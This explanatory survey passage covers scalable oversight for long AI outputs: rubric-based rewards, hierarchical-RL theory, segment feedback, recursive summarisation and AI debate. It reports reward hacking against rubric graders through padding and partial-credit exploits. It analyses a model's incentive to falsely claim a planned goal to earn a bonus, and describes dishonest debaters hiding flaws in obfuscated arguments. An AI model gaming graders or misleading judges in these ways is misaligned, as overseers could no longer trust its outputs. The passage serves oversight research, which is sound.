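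Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. By that rule, the 20,000-word report should get process feedback. But its steps are arguments and choices of data, which no formal tool can check, so a person has to understand each step well enough to label it.

### Rubrics as rewards

A developer can also divide the standard for judging a text into separate criteria, instead of dividing the text itself. A rubric lists the criteria for one task. An AI grader, which is a language model used in place of the judge, then checks which criteria an answer meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria to train a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. AI systems wrote the rubrics from reference answers, so the developer didn't have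 to pay experts to write each one.

The simplest reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The value $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a rubric for the cooking question has one criterion of each kind: explain the lower boiling point (essential), say that food cooks more slowly (important), give an example temperature (optional), and avoid false statements (pitfall). The five-sentence answer meets all but the last, so it scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69.

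A grader using a rubric judges several qualities separately, but the model is still trained on one number for the whole answer. A score of 0.69, for example, doesn't show which sentence was false. Rubrics therefore make a score easier to explain, but they don't solve the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which parts of the text raised or lowered the score.

Gunjal and colleagues got stronger results when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10 than when they used a weighted sum of the criteria. This fits the earlier evidence from army interviews that an overall rating is more useful after separate ones. Compared with a grader that had no rubric, the best version produced relative improvements in scores of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

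Much of the benefit seems to come from the expert knowledge in the rubric. In a separate test on HealthBench, a model trained without rubrics scored 23.9%, and one whose grader compared answers with a reference answer scored 31.7%. Training with rubrics that an AI system wrote without seeing a reference answer gave only 32.0%, while rubrics based on reference answers gave 35.9% and human-written ones 34.8%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question.

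The same AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and marked the final test, which weakens the medical results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model trains against that grader. As training went on, a panel of three stronger AI models checked the criteria that the grader had newly started to credit. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

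Both graders mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or matched the general topic but not the specific claim. A person hurrying through a checklist would probably make the same mistakes.

A better grader didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. When the panel judged medical answers with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. After training, completeness was 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness was 0.85 lower, relevance 1.10 lower and conciseness 2.91 lower.

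Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. The explanation is plausible but rests on correlations, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics. The panel was made up of AI models, which might mark long answers down more or less than people would.

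Rubric training is spreading to tasks that have no automatic check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes a rubric for intermediate reasoning that distinguishes well-reasoned right answers from lucky ones.

### When detailed feedback doesn't help

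A list of criteria is a guess about what people care about. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model built on poorly chosen criteria can perform worse than one that uses none. The study used about 5,000 AI-generated images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was bright, distorted or faithful to the prompt, and then combined them into a rating.

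The direct model predicted people's ratings better. When new people compared images picked by each kind of model, the result was almost a tie, 25.6% to 24.9%, and the rest were unsure. An AI system had supplied the attribute scores, which may have been wrong, so this isn't a clean test of human feedback.

To separate these explanations, Collins and colleagues replaced people's ratings with an artificial rule based on three of the attributes. A reward model that learned those three did better than one that learned only the final verdict. Adding more attributes helped little, and a model trained only on attributes outside the rule did far worse. So detailed feedback can help when developers know which details affect the verdict, but they usually don't know this about real judges.

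Comparing two images on eight separate attributes also took people longer, at 186 seconds in total compared with 53 seconds for an overall comparison. For some attributes, they could rarely choose between the images. When asked which was funnier, they were unsure 98.6% of the time.

### Good parts, bad whole

Training on small units creates its own faults, and padding is the easiest to produce. The five-sentence answer has four true sentences and one false one, so its sentence scores add up to 3. Adding ten true but obvious sentences would raise the total to 13 and the average from 0.6 to 0.87 without correcting the false one. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward model for relevance, answers became 76% longer and copied large amounts of text from the passages, and their completeness score nearly tripled.

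Step-by-step reasoning can also fill up with steps that add little. In an early phase of data collection, Lightman and colleagues had labellers rate several candidates for each next step, then continued the solution from a randomly selected positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. Scoring a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct discourages this, because every extra step lowers the score slightly, but it also penalises careful solutions for being long.

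A wrong step can also earn a reward because it looks right. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves one back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. An AI solution claimed that there were five ways to swap balls of the same colour, one per colour, and the reward model accepted the claim. There are ten, because after Alice's move Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions favours mistakes like this one, and reinforcement learning can make them more common.

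Contradictions between parts are harder to discourage. If a developer trains a model on separate scores for the 40 sections, neither section 6 nor section 31 receives a lower score because their growth rates differ. Training could even encourage the contradiction if one section is more convincing with a high rate and the other with a low rate. The translation study with stitched-together documents showed that segment scores can miss such faults entirely.

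One way to judge parts is to score each by how much it changes the whole. Wu and colleagues tested this on toxic language. An automatic tool rated the text before and after each new sentence, and the sentence's reward was the drop in toxicity. These rewards add up to the change in the whole text's score, so the model gets feedback on each part while still being trained to improve the whole. Its worst outputs averaged 0.081 on the tool's toxicity scale, compared with 0.130 for a model that got one score at the end.

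In the agent's report, a contradiction would then count against section 31, where it first appears. But someone would have to reread the report from the start and judge it after each of its 40 sections, which means reading 410,000 words, or about 28 hours at 240 words a minute. Only an automatic grader could do this for every training example, and it would have to detect contradictions across the whole report.

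## What can be proved when only short pieces can be judged

Experiments on training with judgements of parts have had mixed results, and each covered only one kind of output. A mathematical model can show more generally when judging the parts is enough, if real judges and outputs fit its assumptions. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built such a model for outputs too long for anyone to judge whole. Their results are theorems about an idealised judge, and they ran no experiments.

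### A judge with a length limit

In the model, a judge gives reliable feedback on anything up to a threshold length, but not on anything longer. The output consists of $H_h$ pieces with $H_l$ steps each, and the threshold is the larger of those two numbers. The whole output, at $H_h \times H_l$ steps, is therefore too long to judge reliably, but the judge can assess any single piece, or a plan that lists all the pieces.

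If each word counts as a step, the agent's 20,000-word report has 40 sections of 500 steps each. A judge who can assess at most 500 steps at a time could assess one section or a 40-item outline, but not the whole report. In principle, the same judge could supervise a report of 250,000 words, divided into 500 sections of 500 words each.

Yan and Lipton use the example of a model that learns to write long argumentative essays. They divide the work between high-level and low-level policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. The high-level policy takes the essay so far and chooses what to add, such as "an argument using X". A low-level policy then writes that argument. A goal function links the two by specifying what the essay should look like afterwards, in this case the same essay with the argument using X included. Researchers call this setup goal-conditioned hierarchical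 reinforcement learning. Amodei and colleagues suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning as a route to scalable oversight in 2016.

Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, for example for clear structure, and the essay's value is the sum of these rewards. Yan and Lipton measure learning by regret, which is the total value lost while the model learns:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (V^* - V_k)$$

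Here $V_k$ is the expected value of the model's $k$-th essay, and $V^*$ is the expected value under the best policies that reach every goal they set. If $V^*$ is 100 and the first three essays are worth 60, 80 and 90, the regret is 40 + 20 + 10 = 70. When regret grows more slowly than the number of essays, the average gap between $V^*$ and $V_k$ shrinks.

### Why reaching the goal earns a bonus

Suppose section 12 of the report should argue that demand will grow, and section 13 builds on that argument. One draft of section 12 makes the argument and is worth 6. A livelier draft covers the history of the industry instead and is worth 8. Section 13 would be worth 9 after the first draft but only 3 after the second, so the two sections together are worth 15 with the first draft and 11 with the second. If a judge scores section 12 alone, training will favour the livelier draft and make the report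 worse.

A bonus of more than 2 for making the assigned argument would fix this example. In general, nobody knows how much a missed goal will cost, because the cost depends on sections that don't exist yet. Yan and Lipton therefore make the bonus at least as large as the greatest possible loss:

$$\text{reward for a piece} = \text{sum of its step rewards} + \kappa \times [\text{1 if it reaches the goal, otherwise 0}]$$

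with $\kappa = \max(C, 2H_hH_l)$. The whole output can earn at most $H_hH_l$, so a missed goal can't cost more than that in later sections. The factor of two also covers errors in the learner's forecast of what those sections will be worth. $C$ is a constant large enough that the best low-level policy always reaches its goal.

For the 40-section report, the bonus is at least 40,000, while a section can earn at most 500 for its words. In practice this is close to a pass-or-fail rule, because any section that makes its assigned argument beats any section that doesn't.

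The bonus also makes planning easier. While the low-level policies are still learning, the same outline produces a different report each week, so it is hard for the high-level policy to learn which outlines are good. If the low-level policies are strongly rewarded for reaching their goals, the high-level policy can plan as if they will reach them.

### Scores for the pieces are enough

When judges give scores, Yan and Lipton's algorithm, Hier-UCB-VI, repeats four steps:

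1. For each goal in each situation, it makes an optimistic estimate of what the best draft could earn. This is the average score so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. Goals it has never tried get the highest possible estimate.
2. It chooses the plan with the highest total estimate, assuming that the model will reach every goal.
3. The low-level policies write the sections, and the judge scores the steps in each one.
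4. The low-level policies learn from the scores, and the algorithm updates its estimates.

The optimism makes the algorithm try uncertain plans until the scores show that they are worse. Yan and Lipton prove that the regret is then at most about

$$\sum_c \left[ U_c(N_c) + H_hH_l\sqrt{N_c} \right]$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The sum runs over the different kinds of piece, $N_c$ is how often the model has written a piece of kind $c$, and $U_c$ is an upper limit on the regret from learning to write that kind. With a standard learning algorithm for the pieces, total regret grows with the square root of the number of reports. The guaranteed average gap therefore shrinks to a tenth when the model has written a hundred times as many.

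The judge never has to score a plan or a whole report, and the losses from separate pieces add up instead of multiplying. If every section reaches its goal but falls 1 point short of the best possible draft of that section, a 40-section report falls 40 points short.

The theorem shows that this kind of learning is possible, but it may take too many reports to be practical. If we set the constants and logarithms to one, the second term alone requires about $|C|H_h/\varepsilon^2$ reports to bring the average shortfall below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the maximum value, where $|C|$ is the number of kinds of piece. With 40 kinds, 40 sections per report and a 10% shortfall, that is 160,000 reports.

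Text may have far more than 40 kinds of piece. Yan and Lipton count two pieces as the same kind only if they have equivalent states, transitions and rewards. They illustrate this with a maze of identical rooms, where a learner that has found the north door in one room can find it in all of them. But in the essay example, the state includes everything written so far, which is hardly ever the same twice. A practical system would need to generalise from one section to another, which this theorem doesn't cover.

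### Comparisons of the pieces may not be enough

Suppose a report on a new tram line could open with an argument about either cost or safety. Judges compare cost drafts with each other and safety drafts with each other, but never a cost draft with a safety draft. In one possible world, any safety draft is worth 5 points more than an equally well-written cost draft, and in another it is worth 5 points less.

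Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two drafts' values affects the judge's choice. The 5 points apply equally to both safety drafts in a pair, so they cancel, and judges make each choice with the same probability in both worlds. A deterministic learning rule will therefore choose the wrong opening in one of the worlds and lose 5 points, however many comparisons it has. Choosing by coin toss would lose 2.5 points on average. Yan and Lipton's proof has the same structure, with a single choice between two goals.

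Scores avoid this problem only if judges use the same scale for every goal. If a judge interprets the question as "how good is this as a cost argument?", an excellent cost draft and an excellent safety draft both get 9, and the 5-point difference disappears again. A developer who relies on section scores should ask how much each section contributes to the report, not only how well it does its assigned job.

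Comparisons within each goal are sometimes enough to judge between arguments for different goals. Yan and Lipton assume that value is a weighted sum of known features. If drafts about cost differ in clarity and evidence, comparing them reveals how much each feature matters. If cost and safety arguments differ from each other only in those two features, the same weights show which argument is better. But if being about safety is valuable in itself, comparing two safety drafts can't reveal that.

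Judges could supply the missing information by comparing plans, such as an outline that opens with cost and one that opens with safety. They could instead compare a finished cost section with a finished safety section, since both are short enough to judge. Comparing sections would be enough in the tram example, and should be enough whenever the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its sections. Comparing plans is useful mainly when the value of a section depends on what surrounds it.

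### Judging a plan as written or as it could be

How good a report will be depends on both its outline and who writes the sections. Suppose outline A would be worth 9 with perfect writing and 4 with the model's current writing, while outline B would be worth 7 with perfect writing and 6 with the model's. A judge will then prefer A if they imagine perfect writing, but B if they consider what the current model would write.

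Yan and Lipton call these two kinds of judgement idealised feedback and current feedback. To give current feedback, the judge has to know how well the model now writes each kind of section, and update that knowledge as the model improves. Idealised feedback doesn't require this knowledge, but its labels don't match the reports the model actually produces. In the example, the judge prefers A by 2 points, but the learner associates this preference with reports worth 4 and 6, and may learn to favour whatever makes the current version of A weak.

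This bias shrinks as the low-level policies improve, so idealised feedback still works with enough labels for the pieces. Yan and Lipton's algorithm for learning from comparisons, Hier-REGIME, first chooses informative pairs of pieces for judges to compare and trains the low-level policies on the answers. It then keeps those policies fixed and has judges compare plans. The guaranteed error shrinks at the rates below, where $N_l$ is the number of comparisons of pieces and $N_h$ is the number of comparisons of plans. The label counts are the numbers needed to bring each term down to 0.1 with all constants set to one.

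| What judges compare | Guaranteed error | Labels for pieces | Labels for plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces only, where these are enough | $N_l^{-1/2}$ | 100 | 0 |
| Pieces, and plans as currently written | $N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2}$ | 100 | 100 |
| Pieces, and plans as if written perfectly | $N_l^{-1/4} + N_h^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 | 100 |

To halve the error, a developer would need 4 times as many labels for the pieces with current feedback and 16 times as many with idealised feedback. By this measure, sparing the judge some effort requires many more labels.

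However, these rates are upper limits on the error, and the slower one may come from a loose step in the proof. The squared error in the learned reward has one part due to random noise in the labels ($x^2$), one due to the bias ($y^2$) and one due to both together (at most $2xy$). Leaving out constants, $x^2$ is about $1/N_h$ and $y^2$ is about $1/N_l$. Yan and Lipton limit the combined part to about $1/\sqrt{N_l}$, and taking the square root gives $N_l^{-1/4}$. But $2xy$ is never larger than $x^2 + y^2$, so the combined part is at most about $1/N_h + 1/N_l$. Using that limit instead gives $N_l^{-1/2}$, the same rate as for current feedback. If this is right, idealised feedback still adds bias, but it doesn't require a hundred times as many labels.

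Robotics researchers face a similar choice. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained a planner on preferences between sequences of subgoals, using labels that don't depend on the robot's current skill. They warn that such a planner may choose subgoals the robot can't reach, so they also use the low-level policy's estimate of how well it can achieve each subgoal. They report improvements of up to 40% over existing methods. A developer of a writing system could try dividing the work in the same way, with people judging which outline is best in principle and the system estimating which sections it can write.

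The developer could also change the recorded plan to match what was written. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a method that replaces each goal in the training data with the state the system reached, so that every goal counts as achieved. If section 12 was supposed to discuss demand but discussed prices, the developer would record an outline that listed prices as the topic, and judges would rate that outline. This would make the outline match the content of the sections, but would not correct a mismatch in the quality of their arguments.

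### Do real judges and reports fit the model?

Real judges don't have a sharp length limit, and the earlier experiments showed that they can miss well-hidden flaws even in a single paragraph. The algorithms allow for noisy labels, so random mistakes on short pieces aren't a serious problem. Consistent mistakes are more serious, because the theorem guarantees only that the model does well by the judges' standard.

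If there is no sharp limit on what people can judge, judgements of whole reports can also be worth paying for. *scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the best way to train future models might be to use far fewer and much more expensive labels than developers use now. Yan and Lipton's model rules out this option because, in it, no amount of time makes a judge reliable above the threshold.

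The length limit also doesn't cover everything the judge has to read. It counts only the steps in the piece being judged, but the reward for those steps can depend on everything written before them. If section 31 contradicts section 6, it should get a lower score, but the judge has to read section 6 to know that. To catch contradictions with any earlier section, the judge has to read all 15,000 words before section 31. A judge who reads only the 500 words of section 31 isn't providing the scores that the theorem assumes.

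Adding up the scores creates a related problem, because the model can represent a contradiction between sections as a lower reward for the later one but doesn't help anyone notice the contradiction. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns more generally that splitting a task can fail when the pieces lose context, and describes which tasks can be split usefully as an open question.

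Yan and Lipton also assume that the model can reach every goal with certainty. They argue that people already know how to set feasible goals for familiar work, for example by outlining an essay before writing it. This is less convincing for research, where nobody may know in advance whether the evidence supports the planned argument. If the outline calls for a section showing that demand will grow, but demand is falling, an honest section misses its goal. The model can still earn the large bonus by claiming growth, as long as the judge believes it. Goals such as "find out whether demand will grow" would reduce this incentive to mislead.

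A feasible goal may still be a poor one. Regret measures how far a report falls short of the best one that the goal function allows, so a model can have zero regret and still write a report that answers the wrong question. Yan and Lipton suggest trying several goal functions and using a standard algorithm to find the one that earns the highest section scores. But this comparison would not reveal any fault that doesn't affect those scores.

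Finally, someone has to know how well the model will carry out each part of a plan. Yan and Lipton leave this to future research and suggest that AI assistance might help. If judges are wrong about the model's current ability, their current feedback is biased too. Lang and Forré's method of modelling what the judge believes could in principle correct for this, but the developer would have to know what kind of report the judge imagined for each outline.

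### Judges who never tire

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, a theoretical study, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) examined whether small pieces help even if judges are equally reliable at any length. They divided an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and gave the learner feedback at the end of each. One of their examples is a car journey that people rate in short clips, such as crossing a junction or parking.

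When the feedback was a thumbs up or down, more segments helped enormously. The limit on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step. If $Hr_{\max}$ is 20, the factor is about 22,000 with one segment, 148 with two, 12 with four and 2.7 with ten. (Another factor grows with $\sqrt{m}$, so the limit doesn't keep improving forever.) Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid nearly the same exponential factor.

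A yes-or-no answer contains very little information when it is almost always the same. In the model, a journey worth 10 gets a thumbs down about once in 22,000 ratings, and a journey worth 9 about once in 8,100, so telling them apart takes a huge number of ratings. If each journey consists of ten equal segments, a segment of the first is worth 1 and gets a thumbs up 73% of the time, while a segment of the second is worth 0.9 and gets one 71% of the time. This difference is still small, but it is much easier to detect.

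The constants in Yan and Lipton's results for comparisons of plans have a similar problem. The error bound grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights, and one of those weights, the goal bonus, is at least twice the length of the whole output. Setting the constants to one, as in the table above, is therefore very generous.

Du and colleagues found that the number of segments hardly mattered when the feedback was a numerical sum of the step rewards. In the earlier example, the rest of a thousand-sentence report drowned out the effect of one sentence. Here the other steps don't count as noise, because Du and colleagues' learner knows which kinds of step each episode contained and estimates the value of all of them together. Real judges also don't provide such sums. A mark out of ten for a whole report is much coarser than the total of thousands of separate scores.

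In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended both findings to problems with very many possible states. They also let the learner choose where to divide each episode, and found that equal segments gave the best guarantee. The judges in their model find every segment equally easy to understand, so this result doesn't justify cutting a report every 500 words regardless of its headings.

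*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* challenges the need for small pieces more directly. It proves that learning from total scores requires at most polynomially more data than learning from step scores, if the training data include enough of the actions a good policy would take. The difference can still be large, because the guaranteed error grows with $H^{3/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Going from 20 steps to 200 could require 1,000 times as many scored outputs for the same guarantee. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, estimates that for chains of reasoning, step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100, compared with feedback on the whole chain.

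These results weaken the argument that developers need step labels to find out which step went wrong. They don't help an overloaded judge, because they depend on accurate scores for whole outputs, which Yan and Lipton assume nobody can provide.

The gap in ability between the supervisor and the system may limit oversight more than length does. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a contest in which the chance of success depends on that gap. With a gap of 400 Elo points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for a debating game and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games. Those rates fell further for stronger systems. A supervisor that far behind may misjudge even a single paragraph, and Yan and Lipton's guarantees don't apply to pieces the judge can't assess correctly.

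## Splitting work that no one can check whole: recursive decomposition and debate

Yan and Lipton assume that a long output already comes in pieces short enough to judge. Researchers have proposed two ways of using AI systems to produce such pieces. In recursive decomposition, people and AI systems keep splitting a task into smaller parts until a person can check each one. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer until they disagree about only one small claim, which a person then judges.

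Debate leaves the person much less to judge. Suppose every claim in an argument rests on four smaller claims, down through five levels. The lowest level then has 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, claims, about as many as the agent's report has sentences. Checking the whole tree means judging all of them. A debate follows a single path down the tree, so the person judges only the claim at the end of it.

### Building up from tasks people can check

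*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a form of recursive decomposition called iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of an AI model, and combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. With the improved model's help, the person can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

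At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those answers. With the model's help, the person can then answer questions that split into easy ones, and the model learns to copy those answers too.

One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. The person asks which is cheaper, which is more useful and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits further into what similar projects have cost. The person still decides how to weigh cost against usefulness, and the model is meant to learn from those decisions too.

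The experiments used five puzzles, and a hand-written program, rather than a person, split them into smaller questions. In one puzzle, the model saw a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its position after 32 shuffles, you can find its position after 16, then ask where an item in that position goes after another 16. Five halvings reduce the question to a single shuffle, which the model can look up. Models trained this way learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as models trained on the right answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other models needed tens of millions of right answers.

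These puzzles split perfectly, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks.

Recursive reward modelling uses the same idea to help a person judge an output. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of training an AI system to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgement would take too long, so other AI systems summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People first train these assistants on tasks that a person can judge without help. The AI critics described earlier, which point out faults to reviewers, are a one-step version of this method.

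The list of things to check has to be complete. If no assistant checks whether the plot makes sense, training doesn't reward the novelist for writing plots that do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests having one AI system propose the list and another criticise what it leaves out. It is an open question whether mistakes accumulate from one system to the next. An assistant that learned from flawed judgements could mislead the person judging the next system, which might then become a worse assistant.

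### Judging one step without seeing the rest

Both methods assume that people can judge a piece of work without seeing all of it. Factored cognition is the more general idea of solving a complex problem with many people who each see only a small part of it. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with people and no machine learning. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps.

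Judgements of the main claims were no better than chance when the argument was not split into steps. Judging the steps separately made it possible to tell some of the valid arguments from the invalid ones, because arguments for false claims contained steps that looked implausible by themselves.

This is modest support for judging small units, because beating chance is a weak test and the arguments were very short. The method also works only if a false argument has at least one step that looks wrong on its own, so it would miss a contradiction between two steps that each look sound.

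### Summarising whole books

The fullest test of recursive decomposition with human feedback is an early OpenAI paper, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at once.

A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter breaks or other gaps in the text where possible. A passage was usually much shorter than a chapter. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Each step shortened the text by a factor of roughly five to ten.

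| Level | What the model summarised | Typical number per book |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 450 words of the book | 200 |
| First set of summaries | 10–13 passage summaries | 20 |
| Second set of summaries | Up to 8 summaries from the level below | About 3 |
| Whole book | The remaining summaries | 1 |

To provide some context, the researchers also gave the model its summaries of earlier parts of the book, as many as would fit.

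People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons for RLHF. When comparing summaries, people considered how well each one covered the important points, whether it was accurate and whether it made sense by itself. At higher levels, they also considered whether it described the larger story instead of listing events. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, and they didn't go back to the book.

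Splitting the work saved a lot of time. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and writing a summary took another hour, in total over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. At the lowest level, judges needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage and one and a half minutes to compare two summaries.

But the method saved time by having people judge only a sample of the passages and relying on the model to generalise. Checking all 200 passages of one book at four minutes each would take more than 13 hours, about as long as reading the book and writing a summary. The method therefore reduced the human time needed to train a summariser, but not the time needed to verify any particular summary.

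For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently for GPT-3 to have seen them in training. They rated summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5. Some human-written summaries received the same scores, but the model's summaries were much worse on average.

### What the summaries lost

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step. Errors from every level accumulated in the final summary, but judges at each level saw only the errors made there. For instance, in one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. A judge one level up would see a proposal in both the summary and its input, and would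 have no reason to object.

Other errors involved information that seemed unimportant where it appeared. In a mystery, an early detail may matter only because of the ending. A growing resentment between two characters may consist of many small moments, none worth including in a 100-word summary. Readers also found that the model confused characters, handled flashbacks badly and often listed events instead of telling a story, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he was president.

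The agent's report would have the same problem. If each section summary keeps a given detail one time in five, the conflicting growth rates in sections 6 and 31 both survive the first round of summarising only one time in 25. Anyone who judges the report from its summaries will usually be unable to notice the contradiction.

Wu and colleagues thought it would be better to let judges consult the book, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. They didn't do this because GPT-3 couldn't read enough text and because it would have made the judges' work harder. Later models can read whole books at once, which removes the first obstacle. Judges could then check a claim against the book, though they would first have to suspect it was wrong. The summaries can help them find the relevant passage, because a judge can trace a claim down through the levels to the text it came from.

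Christiano and colleagues defend decomposition more generally by arguing that splitting doesn't have to be efficient or complete. Even if ten copies of a model working together do only slightly better than one, their answer is still useful for training. The trained model also doesn't have to split the problem itself, so it may learn to consider the whole. This answers the complaint that splitting is clumsy well, but it doesn't help with faults that every split hides. If the combined answers never mention contradictions between distant sections, the model has no examples from which to learn to report them.

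### How debate narrows a dispute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second AI system reviews the change and claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which uses code from a shared library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the installed version behaves differently. A person can settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the program.

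The judge doesn't need to check the other steps, because the opponent has an incentive to attack the weakest one. This is a big advantage over random sampling, which usually misses a rare fault. Debate could also catch contradictions between sections. An opponent that has read the agent's whole report can quote the growth rates from sections 6 and 31, so the judge can compare two sentences instead of reading 20,000 words.

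The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited computing power can use debate to decide much harder questions than they could alone. But the proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

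Her example uses prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't find the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false. The honest debater has to say which, but can only guess. If the guess is correct, the dishonest debater divides that interval into ten again. The chance of guessing correctly in five rounds in a row is one in 100,000.

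Long arguments outside mathematics could have the same structure. An AI system might defend a false conclusion with a hundred plausible steps, and an opponent might have good reasons to reject the conclusion but no way to find the faulty step. A judge who rules for whoever wins the last small dispute would then usually rule for the wrong side.

One earlier solution dropped the recursive splitting and had debaters write out the complete argument in a form people can check. This protects the honest debater but saves much less work, because for the program above, the debaters would have to document in detail how and why every piece of code works.

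### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice must then choose a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim further, and they continue until the remaining question is small enough for a person to judge.

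Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false, so Alice's main claim fails. Whichever subclaim she challenges will turn out to be true in nine debates out of ten, as Bob estimated, so on average she gains nothing, and Bob can win without finding the false subclaim.

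The method makes honest arguments harder to win too, because Bob can cast doubt on true subclaims. For the proof that an honest Alice still wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly. They also assume that the argument is stable, which means that if the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, then

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\epsilon$$

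for a reasonably small number $\rho$.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be true has a $\rho$ of 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With three levels, this is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for arguments that need all ten steps at every level, so long chains of necessary steps produce a very weak training signal.

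Alice may lose with an argument that is correct but unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable because stability is needed only to accept good arguments, not to reject bad ones.

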